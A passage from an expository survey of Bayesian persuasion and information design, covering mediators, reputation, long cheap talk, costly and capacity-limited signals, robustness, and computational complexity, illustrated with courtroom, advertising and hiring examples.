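The general solution combines both envelopes. When the sender controls the report, he sends only the messages that are worth most to him. Let g be the receiver's average belief after these messages and b her average belief after all the others, which have total probability k. The sender's best payoff is the largest value of

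(1 − k) × h + k × cav[min(v, h)](b), where h is the quasiconcave envelope of v at g

The choice of b, g and k must satisfy two conditions:

- kb + (1 − k)g = prior
- (1 − k) × g(state) ≥ (1 − c) × prior(state), for every state

The best messages are all worth the same to the sender, as in cheap talk, so the first term uses the quasiconcave envelope. The other messages come only from an independent institution and can differ in value, so the second term uses a concave hull. But v is capped at h in that term, because the sender would switch to any message worth more. The last condition ensures that the best messages cover every case in which the sender controls the report.

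Lipnowski and colleagues show that whenever commitment has any value, a sudden drop like the leader's occurs at some prior and some level of credibility. The drop rarely occurs at full credibility, so results that assume perfect commitment usually still hold when there is a small chance of corruption.

### A mediator who cannot check

An online platform can commit to a rule for passing on a seller's claims about a product, but it often can't verify those claims. Economists call such a platform a mediator. Forges describes an example by Andrés Salamanca that uses the receiver from the earlier four-action example. The receiver takes j1 at beliefs up to 1/4, j2 up to 1/2, j3 up to 3/4 and j4 above that. The sender now gets 2, 0, 3 and 1 from these actions, whatever the state, and the prior probability of state 1 is 0.4.

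The mediator asks the sender for the state. If he reports state 1, it recommends j3 with probability 3/4 and j4 with probability 1/4. If he reports state 2, it recommends j1 or j3 with equal probability. Either report is worth 2.5 to him, so he may as well tell the truth. The receiver is willing to follow each recommendation:

| Recommendation | Probability | Belief in state 1 | Sender's payoff |
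|---|---|---|---|
| j1 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| j3 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 3 |
| j4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

These are the expected payoffs under each form of communication:

| | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 3.6 |
| Cheap talk | 2 | 3.93 |
| Mediator | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Commitment | 2.8 | 3.8 |

With commitment, the sender would never let the receiver reach j4, which is the sender's second-worst outcome. The mediator needs j4 to deter the sender from falsely reporting state 1. Without it, a report of state 1 would always lead to j3, and the sender would report state 1 in both states.

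Corrao and Dai show that a mediator weakens the indifference condition of cheap talk. The sender's payoff may vary with the receiver's belief, but the two must have zero covariance. If his payoff tended to be higher when the receiver thought state 1 more likely, he would always report state 1. In the example, the belief differs from the prior by −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. Multiplying each difference by its probability and the sender's payoff, then adding the products, gives a covariance of −0.4 × 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.

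A mediator helps when a belief fairly near the prior is good for the sender and a belief further out in the same direction is bad for him, as with j3 and j4. A stronger belief in guilt never hurts the prosecutor, so he has no such deterrent and a mediator can't help him. Corrao and Dai also prove that if commitment is worth more to the sender than cheap talk, a mediator who can't check his reports never gets him the full value of commitment.

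Forges shows that a mediator can achieve the same result without the sender's report or any other information about the state, by giving the two players private, correlated instructions before the sender speaks. The sender then sends one of two messages. Sometimes he knows that a certain message will lead to j3, and sometimes he knows only that it will lead to j3 or j4 with equal probability. In the second case he expects a payoff of 2 from it, the same as from the message that leads to j1, so he is willing to let his choice depend on the state.

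### Can a reputation replace commitment?

A sender who expects to give advice many times may tell the truth now so that people will believe him later. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) studies a construction firm that proposes projects to a succession of mayors. One project in three is good, but only the firm knows which, and it wants them all approved. A mayor approves a project if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. She can see every past report and how each project turned out.

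With commitment, the firm would recommend all the good projects and half of the bad ones, and mayors would approve two-thirds of the total. Without commitment, if the firm dealt with only one mayor, she would ignore its report. If it deals with a series of mayors, they can enforce complete honesty by threatening to ignore the firm forever after a single lie. The firm stays honest if it values its next project at more than three-quarters of the current one, and mayors then approve only the good projects, which are one in three.

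Reputation can't get the firm more than one-third of its projects approved on average. To lie about only some bad projects, the firm must be indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so each lie must lose it as much in future approvals as it gains today. Because the firm is indifferent each time, it would expect the same payoff if it happened never to lie. But mayors would then approve at most the good projects, which are one-third of the total.

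A patient sender can do as well as one who can commit only if the best signal always sends the same message in a given state. A school that gives an A to every student above a cutoff could rely on its reputation instead of commitment. The prosecutor could not, because the best signal requires flagging some innocent defendants and clearing others.

Best and Quigley suggest a remedy they call a coin and cup. Before each report, the firm privately looks at a coin under a cup. It recommends a bad project only if the coin shows heads, and it lifts the cup after the mayor has decided. The mayor still faces the right mixture of truth and lies, but later mayors can check that the firm followed its rule, so nobody has to punish it. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, also finds that a sender can achieve the commitment outcome without punishments that reduce its payoff if people see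 only coarse summary statistics of past accuracy, as they often do online.

Threats to stop listening may also lack credibility when the receiver is long-lived, because carrying them out hurts both sides. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) shows that such threats can support the receiver's best payoff, but that if the players can renegotiate, the receiver cannot get close to that payoff and the players typically have to compromise.

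### Long conversations

In a zero-sum repeated game, the informed player is willing to follow his lottery without commitment. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns allowed other payoffs in 1968 and studied what they called joint plans. In a joint plan, the informed player uses his early actions as a message, and both players then follow an agreed pattern of play that reveals nothing more. If either player deviates, the other punishes him. With these more general payoffs, they had to require separately that the informed player be indifferent, meaning that in each state he expects the same long-run payoff from every message he uses. Forges reports that later work proved that an equilibrium of this kind always exists.

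Aumann and his coauthors also found equilibria that need more than one message, with a lottery between messages. Players who don't trust each other can run a fair lottery by each choosing 1 or 2 at random at the same moment. Their choices match with probability 1/2, and neither player can change that probability alone. This is called a jointly controlled lottery, and players can adapt it to any odds.

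A standard example shows why a lottery helps. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver loses the squared distance between her action and the state, and the sender wants her action to be 0.1 higher than she does. The best single message says whether the state is above or below 0.3. A conversation like those Krishna and Morgan proposed does slightly better:

1. The sender says whether the state is below 0.2. If it is, the receiver chooses 0.1 and the conversation ends.
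2. Otherwise, they hold a joint lottery. With probability 4/9 the conversation ends, and she chooses 0.6.
3. With probability 5/9, he says whether the state is below 0.4, and she chooses 0.3 or 0.7.

Without the lottery, a sender who saw a state just below 0.2 would claim that it was high, because the resulting action of 0.3 is almost ideal for him. The lottery makes this lie risky. At exactly 0.2, his loss is 0.2² = 0.04 if he says that the state is low, and his expected loss is 4/9 × 0.3² = 0.04 if he says that it is high. The receiver's expected loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and the sender's falls by the same amount.

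Conversation matters more when the sender and receiver disagree more. Forges reports that a single message conveys nothing if the sender's preferred action is more than 0.25 above the receiver's. Conversations with a lottery can still convey some information when the gap is up to about 0.35, and a mediator can when it is up to 0.5.

In 1985, Sergiu Hart described every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game using a step-by-step process. At each step, either the informed player reveals something, which moves the belief while his expected payoff in each state stays the same, or the players hold a lottery, which moves payoffs while the belief stays the same. The process must approach a point where the players have an equilibrium that reveals nothing more. In *Long Cheap Talk* (2003), Aumann and Hart proved a similar result for conversations before a single decision.

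Some of these processes have no fixed limit on their length. A simplified version of an example known as the "four frogs" tracks only the belief and one payoff. Suppose talk can end only at the pairs (1/3, 0), (0, 2/3), (2/3, 1) and (1, 1/3), where the first number is the belief and the second is the payoff. Each step below has two equally likely results:

| Current pair | Step | Talk ends at | Or moves to |
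|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | Lottery | (1/3, 0) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| (1/3, 2/3) | Message | (0, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| (2/3, 2/3) | Lottery | (2/3, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (2/3, 1/3) | Message | (1, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |

The conversation lasts only two steps on average, but it can't have a deadline. With a deadline, the final step would have to lead to two end points with the same belief or the same payoff, and no two end points share either. Forges constructed a hiring game with this structure, in which a job candidate of any type does much better in an open-ended conversation than in one with a deadline.

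Extra rounds don't always help the sender. Lipnowski and Ravid show that if his payoff doesn't depend on the state, he can reach his best payoff with a single message, though Forges notes that longer talk may still benefit the receiver. Endless revelation also matters less when players discount future payoffs. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (Pęski, 2008) studies patient players with two possible states, when the uninformed player's payoffs don't depend on the state. Under a mild condition on payoffs, every equilibrium payoff can be approximated as closely as desired by equilibria in which the informed player reveals information only a limited number of times.

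A sender who can prove what he knows may also benefit from a longer conversation. In an example from Forges and Koessler's *Long Persuasion Games*, an expert does better, whatever he knows, if he talks first and produces his proof later.

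## What if signals are costly or the receiver is not fully known?

Suppose again that the sender can commit, but evidence costs money or he is unsure how the receiver will respond to it. The concave hull still gives his best payoff if that payoff is an average, over messages, of a function of the posterior alone. The splitting lemma and the proof then work as before, with that function in place of v.

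### Paying for evidence

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, assume that a signal's cost is proportional to the expected fall in uncertainty. They measure uncertainty with a function H(p) that is concave, so that information never raises uncertainty on average. The usual choice is entropy, which with two states is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the receiver is certain and peaks at about 0.69 when p = 1/2. If each unit of entropy costs k to remove, the sender's payoff is

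sum of w_s × v(p_s) − k × [H(prior) − sum of w_s × H(p_s)] = sum of w_s × [v(p_s) + kH(p_s)] − kH(prior)

The last term is the same for every signal, so the sender takes the hull of v + kH, finds its value at the prior, and subtracts kH(prior).

In the courtroom, the best signal still raises the judge's belief to 0.5 after a flag. After a clearance, her belief is the lower solution of 4p(1 − p) = e^(−2/k), as long as this is below the prior of 0.3. The table measures costs in convictions per 100 defendants:

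| Price k | Belief after a clearance | Convictions | Cost | Convictions minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 57 | 15 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 12 | No investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A clearance no longer proves innocence, because entropy is infinitely steep at p = 0 and the last step to certainty would cost more than it is worth. The judge still reaches 70 just verdicts whatever the signal costs, because a flag at most makes her indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

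Other receivers may lose or gain when signals become more costly. In one of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, the state has two parts. When signals are free, the sender reveals everything about the part that matters less to the receiver and nothing about the other. When signals are costly, he reveals something about the part that matters more, and the receiver is better off.

The price of a drug trial does not depend on what people already believe about the drug, so Gentzkow and Kamenica measure the fall in uncertainty from a fixed reference belief. The concave hull method still works, but the cost of each message must be multiplied by the message's probability under the reference belief divided by its probability under the prior. The 2013 draft omits this factor. With k = 2 and a reference belief of 1/2, the draft puts the judge's belief after a clearance at 0.15, when it should be about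 0.13.

### Which costs break the method

The method can fail for other costs, such as those that depend on more than the posteriors. Suppose a test reports l or r, and its cost is the probability of l in state L plus the probability of r in state R. A perfect test costs 2. If the sender swaps the two labels, the test leads to the same beliefs but costs 0, so no function of the belief can reproduce this cost. The method also fails for a cost that grows with the square of the total fall in entropy, because the cost of one message depends on what the other messages reveal.

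Economists call a cost posterior-separable if it is an average of some function of the posterior. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) distinguishes this from the stronger condition that the cost is the expected fall in a function H from prior to posterior, with the same H for every prior. Without the stronger condition, the total cost of two signals may depend on their order.

Some realistic costs have the stronger property. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) considers a sender who repeats a noisy test, paying each time, and eventually stops. The sender's expected total cost equals the expected fall in a function of the belief. The concave hull method works as well with this function as with entropy.

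The same mathematics applies to a person deciding how closely to study a question. In models of rational inattention, which Hébert and Woodford trace to Christopher Sims, a decision maker chooses her own signal, and its cost is proportional to the mutual information between the signal and the state, which is the expected fall in entropy. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025) therefore finds her best signal with a hull, using her own best expected payoff in place of v. If the judge studied the cases herself at a unit cost of k = 1, her belief would end at 0.27 or 0.73, and she would convict about 7 defendants in 100. At the same unit cost, the prosecutor's signal raises her belief only to 0.5 and gets 57 convictions.

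The value function can include instruments other than information. Ozbek (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, studies a principal who can pay, after each message, to shift an agent's threshold through training or internal controls. At each belief, the principal either leaves the agent alone or pays just enough to change the action. The concave hull of the resulting value function gives the best signal. Cheaper training can lead the principal to buy less information, because the agent already acts well, or more, because the agent now uses it better.

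### Side constraints and limited capacity

Suppose a court rule requires investigations to produce just verdicts in at least 80% of cases. The signal the prosecutor would choose without the rule achieves only 70%. At belief p, the judge's verdict is just with probability max(p, 1 − p), so the rule sets a minimum for the average of this probability over posteriors. The prosecutor can account for the rule with a multiplier t. He adds t × max(p, 1 − p) to v, as if each just verdict earned him a bonus of t, and looks for the t at which an optimal signal produces exactly 80% just verdicts.

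Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, prove that this works for any constraint that the average of some function g must be at least γ. The sender's best payoff is the smallest value, over all t ≥ 0, of

cav(v + tg)(prior) − tγ

Under the court rule, the right bonus is t = 1. The new function is 1 − p below 0.5 and 1 + p from 0.5 upward, and its concave hull is the line 1 + p. The best payoff is 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5, or 50 convictions per 100 defendants. The line touches the function at 0 and at every belief from 0.5 upward, so the bonus alone does not determine which signal to use. To satisfy the rule as well, the prosecutor must flag the 30 guilty defendants and 20 innocent ones.

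Le Treust and Tomala developed the method for senders who can transmit only a limited amount of information. In their example, a firm presents many projects, half of them good, to investors who approve a project only if it is at least 7/8 likely to be good. The firm can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects:

| Strategy | Projects approved per 100 |
|---|---|
| No limit on messages | 57 |
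| Discuss only half of the projects | 29 |
| One message for each pair | 33 |
| One long code for very many projects | Up to 52 |

Suppose the firm has 24 pairs of projects, of which 6 contain two good projects, 12 contain one, and 6 contain none. The firm recommends all 6 pairs with two good projects and 2 of the pairs with one. Of the 16 projects in those 8 pairs, 14 are good, so the investors approve them all.

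With very many projects, the only limit that matters is the channel's capacity, in bits per project. The average entropy after the messages must be at least the prior's entropy minus this capacity. The multiplier on this constraint is the marginal value of capacity. It is about 0.41 in this example, so an extra hundredth of a bit per project would win about 0.4 more approvals per 100 projects. The firm behaves as it would under an entropy cost, even though it faces only a capacity limit.

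Le Treust and Tomala also consider a channel that flips one message in four. With a single project and a single message, the investors' belief cannot exceed 3/4, which is too low for them to approve the project. If the firm encodes many projects together, with one use of the channel per project, it can get close to 30% of them approved.

### Too few messages

The concave hull no longer gives the sender's best payoff if the sender has a single decision to influence and fewer messages than the problem requires. *The Value of Precise Communication in Persuasion* (Turkel and Aybas, 2019) describes a financial adviser whose client is unsure whether an asset will rise, hold steady or fall, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The client can bet on a rise or a fall, and the adviser charges a commission equal to the client's expected gain. With three messages, the adviser reveals the state and earns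 0.42 on average. With two, the best signal reveals only whether the asset will rise, and the adviser earns 0.30.

When the number of messages is limited, the proof of the hull result fails at the step that replaces two rounds of messages with a single signal. If each round uses two messages, the combined signal may need four. Adjusting v cannot fix this, because the limit is on the number of posteriors, not on an average over them. Turkel and Aybas instead search among small sets of posteriors that lie where the receiver's action changes.

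### A receiver with private information

Suppose the prosecutor does not know which judge will hear the case. Three-quarters of judges convict at a belief of 0.5, and the rest convict only at 0.8. Duboscq and de Gournay (2025), in *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion*, average the sender's payoff over the receiver's possible types and then take the concave hull of the average. The averaged v is 0 below 0.5, 0.75 from 0.5 to just below 0.8, and 1 from 0.8 up. At the prior of 0.3, the prosecutor should aim for a belief of 0.5, and he expects 45 convictions per 100 defendants. If only half of the judges convicted at 0.5, he should aim for 0.8 and expect 37.5.

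A message now recommends an action to each type, such as "convict if you are lenient". The method also works when the judge has privately heard a witness, as long as the prosecutor knows how the testimony depends on guilt and his test reveals nothing about the testimony beyond what it reveals about guilt. For each belief his test could produce, he can then calculate the chance that she will convict once she considers the testimony too.

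### When the two sides start from different beliefs

Sender and receiver may disagree about the state even before any evidence arrives. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, assume that both know each other's priors and agree on how the signal works. Each player's posterior is then proportional to their prior times the same message probability. So if the sender's posterior is q(k), the receiver's is

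q(k) × r(k) ÷ [sum over states j of q(j) × r(j)], where r(k) = receiver's prior(k) ÷ sender's prior(k)

The sender can therefore write his payoff as a function of his own posterior alone and evaluate its concave hull at his own prior.

Suppose the prosecutor's prior is 0.5 and the judge's is still 0.3. The judge's belief reaches 0.5 exactly when the prosecutor's reaches 0.7, and by his own estimate he can make this happen with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. The best test is the same as before, but the judge expects it to flag only 60% of defendants. The prosecutor expects this honest evidence to raise her belief from 0.3 to about 0.36 on average, which is closer to his own.

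Disagreement can make a signal useful even when the receiver is already too optimistic. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project worth 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the project's expected value.

| | Value 1 | Value 1.5 | Value 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's prior | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat's prior | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.7 |

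The politician thinks a full test would probably disappoint the bureaucrat, so he commissions one that shows only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5, and if it isn't, effort rises to 1.83. The politician thinks there is a 90% chance that it isn't, so he expects effort of 1.8. If the two shared a prior, no test could have raised expected effort.

### Is the best signal too fragile?

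The prosecutor's best signal leaves the judge indifferent, so she convicts nobody if her threshold is really 0.51. If he aims for 0.51 instead, she still convicts 58.8% of defendants, so a small margin of safety loses him few convictions. If he knows only that her threshold is between 0.49 and 0.51, aiming for 0.51 loses him at most 2.4 convictions per 100 defendants compared with knowing it exactly. He can lose more when the range is wider. To be safe against any threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, he has to aim for 0.9, which gets him only 33 convictions per 100 defendants.

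Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, study small errors about the receiver's payoffs in models with finitely many states and actions. They compare four properties:

- An analyst who knows the receiver's payoffs approximately can predict the sender's best payoff approximately.
- A sender with the same approximate knowledge, who maximizes his payoff against the worst possible receiver, still gets close to the hull.
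- So does a sender who minimizes regret, the gap between what he gets and what he could have had if he had known the receiver.
- The sender can get arbitrarily close to the hull even if the receiver breaks ties against him.

They prove that each property implies the other three. All four hold exactly when some optimal signal avoids what they call critical beliefs. This means that at each posterior the signal produces, the action the receiver takes must be best for her over a whole region of beliefs, not just at a point or along an edge. If another action gives her the same payoff in every state, it must be equally good for the sender at that posterior. The courtroom example meets this condition because convicting is best for the judge at every belief from 0.5 to 1. Almost all models meet it too, in the sense that the receiver payoffs that violate it have measure zero.

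One of their examples that fails involves a job candidate who is qualified with probability 1/2. The candidate's payoff is 1 from a long-term contract, 0.1 from a short-term one and 0 from rejection. The recruiter offers a short-term contract if the probability that the candidate is qualified is at least 0.75, and is willing to offer a long-term one only when certain that the candidate is qualified. Even then, the recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts. Full disclosure gives the candidate an expected payoff of 0.5 if the recruiter breaks the tie in favor of the long-term contract. If the recruiter likes the long-term contract even slightly less, the candidate can get at most 0.067.

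The two cautious approaches then lead to different signals. The candidate maximizes the worst case by aiming for a belief of 0.75, which guarantees 0.067 but rules out a long-term contract. Full disclosure guarantees only 0.05 but has much lower regret, because it yields 0.5 if the long-term contract is available.

Gradwohl and colleagues warn against reading too much into "almost all", because real institutions may produce the exceptions. An official who is punished only for wrongful approvals may approve only when certain. An investor choosing between shares and a loan may accept a mixture of the two only at the belief where they are equally good. And however accurately the sender knows the receiver's payoffs, some robust model requires greater accuracy.

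### Preparing for outside evidence

A sender may know the receiver's payoffs but not what else she will learn. Dworczak and Pavan (2022) found the best signals for a sender who fears the worst outside evidence. Kitano and Yanagita (2026) build on their approach in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*.

Suppose the prosecutor has flagged 60 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty, and a journalist then proves that one of them is guilty. Only 29 of the remaining 59 are guilty, so the judge acquits them all and the prosecutor gets 1 conviction instead of 60. Full disclosure guarantees the prosecutor 30 convictions, because nothing is left for anyone to reveal. No signal can guarantee more, since the journalist might reveal everything.

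The worst-case approach therefore keeps only the signals that guarantee the sender as much as full disclosure does. A signal may leave the receiver unsure which of several states is true only if every belief over those states gives the sender at least as much as revealing the true state would on average. In the courtroom example, only full disclosure meets this condition.

The test is less strict in the earlier example with serious offenders, minor offenders and innocent people. The judge convicts anyone she knows to be guilty of either offense, so the prosecutor can safely hide how serious the offense was, but he must still separate the guilty from the innocent. If several signals pass the test, the sender chooses the one that would be best if no outside evidence arrived. He can still find it with a concave hull, after setting v to minus infinity at every belief the test rules out.

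In Kitano and Yanagita's model, the sender's fears can be milder. The sender associates each signal with a set of more informative signals that might replace it, and judges the signal by the worst of them. They derive this behavior from axioms, one of which is that the sender's fears about leaks don't depend on the actions available to the receiver. They also assume that silence cannot leak, since the receiver has no message to verify. If the prior probability of guilt were 0.7, silence would then be worth 100 convictions to their prosecutor, but it would guarantee only about 40 against a journalist who might reveal anything.

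### Receivers who make mistakes

Some receivers update correctly but do not always choose the best action. Duboscq and de Gournay add a penalty to the receiver's problem that makes her response change smoothly with her belief. Suppose the judge's probability of convicting follows a logistic curve, with a value of 50% at a belief of 0.5 and 88% at 0.6. Using the concave hull of the smooth v, we find that the prosecutor should aim for a belief of about 0.62, which wins him 44% of cases. Aiming for 0.5 would win him only 30%, so he provides stronger evidence than he would to a judge who always chose the best action.

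Other receivers update correctly but worry mainly about bad outcomes. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* studies a receiver who values an action at its average payoff in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 10%. This value is piecewise linear in her belief. The sender can safely merge messages that recommend the same action if the beliefs they produce lie on the same linear piece.

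If the receiver does not update by Bayes' rule, the hull survives as long as her mistaken belief depends only on the correct posterior. The sender evaluates v at the mistaken belief, treats the result as a function of the correct one, and takes the hull. In the courtroom, suppose the judge's belief moves too little or too far from the prior of 0.3:

| Judge's belief moves | Correct belief needed for conviction | Convictions | Just verdicts |
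|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the correct distance | 0.55 | 55 | 75 |
| The correct distance | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
| 125% of the correct distance | 0.46 | 65 | 65 |

A judge who underreacts to new information demands stronger evidence, so she ends up better off than a perfect Bayesian, but a judge who overreacts does worse than if she had ignored the prosecutor.

The method fails if the receiver's belief also depends on how the sender presents the evidence. Suppose the judge treats repeated reports of one test as independent tests. If the prosecutor reports each result twice, he can flag 46 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones, for 76 convictions. With ten reports of each result, he gets 94. By adding reports, he can get as close to 100 as he likes, because the judge's average belief no longer has to equal the prior.

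Ambiguity can have a similar effect. Kitano and Yanagita cite work by Beauchêne and coauthors on senders who choose a set of signals and don't reveal which one they are using. Suppose 27 of 90 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor divides them into a group of 20, all guilty, and a group of 70, of whom 7 are guilty. He marks one group A and the other B, but the judge doesn't know which is which. Whichever mark she sees, the chance of guilt is either 1 or 0.1.

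A Bayesian who thought the two labelings equally likely would learn nothing from the mark and acquit everyone. Suppose instead that the judge compares verdicts by their worst cases and cannot toss a coin to decide. Her worst-case probability of being right is 0.1 if she convicts and 0 if she acquits, so she convicts all 90 defendants and is right in 27 cases. Without the evidence, she would have acquitted them all and been right in 63.

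## Why do many states or several receivers make the problem harder?

With two states the graph of v is a curve, and with three it is a surface, so we can find the hull by eye. The hull theorem also holds for more states, but we can no longer read the answer from a graph, and a brute-force search soon becomes impractical. Even if we consider only beliefs whose probabilities are whole percentages, there are 101 with two states, 5,151 with three and about 4 trillion with ten. Kamenica notes that the hull still helps establish general features of the best signal in large problems, but doesn't immediately give the signal.

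### When only the average matters

Suppose the quality of an advertiser's product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer will purchase the product if she expects its quality to be at least 0.7, and the advertiser wants her to buy. There are infinitely many states, so her belief is a distribution over all of them, but her decision depends only on its mean, m. The advertiser's payoff is therefore 0 if m is below 0.7 and 1 otherwise, so its graph is the same as the prosecutor's but with a higher threshold.

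The hull of this graph overstates how often the advertiser can make a sale. A sender can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, but some distributions of posterior means are impossible even though they average to the prior mean. At the prior mean of 0.5, the hull's height is 0.5/0.7, which would mean sales in 71.4% of cases. The buyer's posterior mean would then have to be exactly 0 in the other 28.6% of cases. That would require 28.6% of products to have quality 0, and almost none do.

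The best signal reveals only whether the quality is above 0.4. Qualities from 0.4 to 1 average 0.7, so the buyer purchases in 60% of cases. To see that no signal does better, suppose she buys in a share s of cases. The average quality in those cases is at most the average quality of the best share s of products, which is 1 − s/2. This is at least 0.7 only if s is at most 0.6.

The hull over means still gives an upper limit on the advertiser's payoff. Kamenica adds that if the hull is above the payoff graph at the prior mean, revealing nothing is not optimal.

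The correct constraint is that the distribution of posterior means must be a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. The sender must be able to produce it by pooling qualities and replacing each with the average of its pool. To check this, let G(x) be the probability that the posterior mean is at most x, and let c(x) be the area under G from 0 to x. Full disclosure gives c(x) = x²/2. Silence gives c(x) = 0 up to x = 0.5 and x − 0.5 after that. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that the feasible signals correspond exactly to the convex functions between these two.

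The signal derived from the hull over means fails this test because it would give c(0.1) = 0.029, which is above the upper limit of 0.005 at that point. The test also confirms that the probability of a purchase can't exceed 60%. The slope of c just to the left of 0.7 is the probability that the buyer doesn't purchase. Since c is convex, c(0.7) is at least 0.2 and c(0.4) is at most 0.08, this slope is at least (0.2 − 0.08)/0.3 = 0.4.

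### Prices for qualities

Dworczak and Martini found a test for optimality that resembles the line we used to certify the prosecutor's signal. It uses a price P(x) for each quality x. A signal is optimal if some price function meets these conditions:

- P is convex and never below the sender's payoff.
- P equals the sender's payoff at every posterior mean that the signal produces.
- P has the same average over these posterior means as over the original qualities.

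Pooling qualities never raises the average of a convex function, so no signal can give the sender an expected payoff above the average of P over the prior. A signal that meets the conditions achieves exactly that average.

In the advertising example, the price of a product of quality x is 0 up to x = 0.4 and (x − 0.4)/0.3 above that. The average price over all qualities is 0.6, as required. A product of quality 1 has a price of 2, because the advertiser can pool it with a product of quality 0.4 and sell both. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that such prices follow from their general duality result.

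They also cover payoffs that depend on more than one average. In a model by Rayo and Segal, a website earns x if a user clicks on an ad that is worth y to the user. If the user clicks with probability equal to the expected value of y, the website's expected profit after a message is

mean of x × mean of y = ¼ × [(mean of x + y)² − (mean of x − y)²]

The website therefore wants to reveal as much as possible about the sum x + y and as little as possible about the difference. For example, if users can tell an ad with x = 1 and y = 0 from one with x = 0 and y = 1, the website earns nothing from either. If they can't, it earns an average of 1/4 from each.

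### Which qualities to pool

When only the mean matters, a mixture of two feasible distributions of means is also feasible, and the sender's payoff from the mixture is the average of the two payoffs. At least one optimal distribution is therefore an extreme point, meaning it is not a mixture of two others. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack describe these extreme points, as do Arieli and coauthors. Each extreme point divides the states into intervals. Within each interval, the sender reveals the state, pools all the states into one message, or uses two messages with different means.

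The advertiser sometimes needs two messages. Suppose the buyer orders two units if she expects a quality of at least 0.4, three if at least 0.6, and none below 0.4. The advertiser should send one message for qualities between 0.35 and 0.85 and another for all the rest. The buyer then expects a quality of 0.6 or 0.4, each with probability 1/2, so he sells 2.5 units on average. The line 5x is a valid price function with the same average, so he cannot do better. If he could pool only neighboring qualities, he would sell at most 2.4 units on average, by pooling everything above 0.2.

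In *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, Augias and Uhe (2025) generalize the set of functions c to a convex function interval, which contains all convex functions that lie between two given convex functions and whose slopes stay within given limits. They show that each extreme point of this set follows one of the two boundaries except on certain intervals, where it is a straight line. In the advertising example, an optimal c follows x²/2 up to 0.4, then a straight line to 0.7, and then the lower boundary.

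This approach can handle a rule that signals must be at least somewhat informative, because the rule raises the lower boundary. Augias and Uhe consider a sender whose payoff is S-shaped in the mean, first convex and then concave. This sender reveals low states and pools high ones, and a stricter rule shrinks the pooled region. Something similar happens to the advertiser if he must reveal at least whether quality is above 0.8. Products above 0.8 still sell, but he can now pool only qualities between 0.6 and 0.8 to reach a mean of 0.7, so his sales fall from 60% to 40%.

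### A linear program over recommendations

If the receiver has finitely many actions, we can avoid beliefs altogether and look for the best recommendations. Let x(a | k) be the probability that the signal recommends action a in state k, and let s and r be the sender's and receiver's payoffs. The sender's problem is to

maximize the sum over k and a of p(k) × x(a | k) × s(a, k)

subject to two sets of constraints. In each state, the probabilities x(a | k) must sum to 1. The receiver must also be willing to follow every recommendation, which requires, for every recommended action a and alternative b,

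sum over k of p(k) × x(a | k) × [r(a, k) − r(b, k)] ≥ 0

All of these expressions are linear in x, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. With n states and m actions, it has n × m variables and m × (m − 1) obedience constraints. For ten states and ten actions, that is 100 variables and 90 obedience constraints, compared with trillions of points in the search over beliefs.

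The difficulty returns when a state describes many things at once. Dughmi, in *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, describes an academic adviser who recommends one of his students to a company. Each student is equally likely to be weak (worth 0 to the company), a short-term achiever (worth slightly more than 1) or a long-term achiever (worth 2). The adviser is soon up for tenure, so he benefits only if the company hires a short-term achiever. With 20 students there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states, and the linear program has about 70 billion variables.

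We can find the answer here by reasoning. The adviser recommends a short-term achiever if there is one and a random student otherwise. The company follows the recommendation because a short-term achiever is worth slightly more than an even chance of a weak student or a long-term achiever. With many students, the adviser almost always gets what he wants, compared with a third of the time if he said nothing and almost never if he told the whole truth.

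Dughmi and Haifeng Xu studied how far such shortcuts extend:

| What the sender knows about the actions' payoffs | Can a fast algorithm find the best signal? |
|---|---|
| They are independent draws from the same known distribution | Yes |
| They are independent draws from different known distributions | Computing the sender's best payoff is #P-hard |
| They may be related in any way, and he can only draw samples | Approximately, if the receiver ignores small gains |

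"Fast" here means the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In the first case, Dughmi and Xu treat the actions as bidders in an auction, with the recommended action as the winner. The algorithm then needs to track only how often an action of each type wins, not every combination of types.

The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions there are, not just whether one exists. A fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in #P, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. But Dughmi points out that the second result doesn't rule out a fast way to produce the right recommendation in each state without computing the sender's overall payoff.

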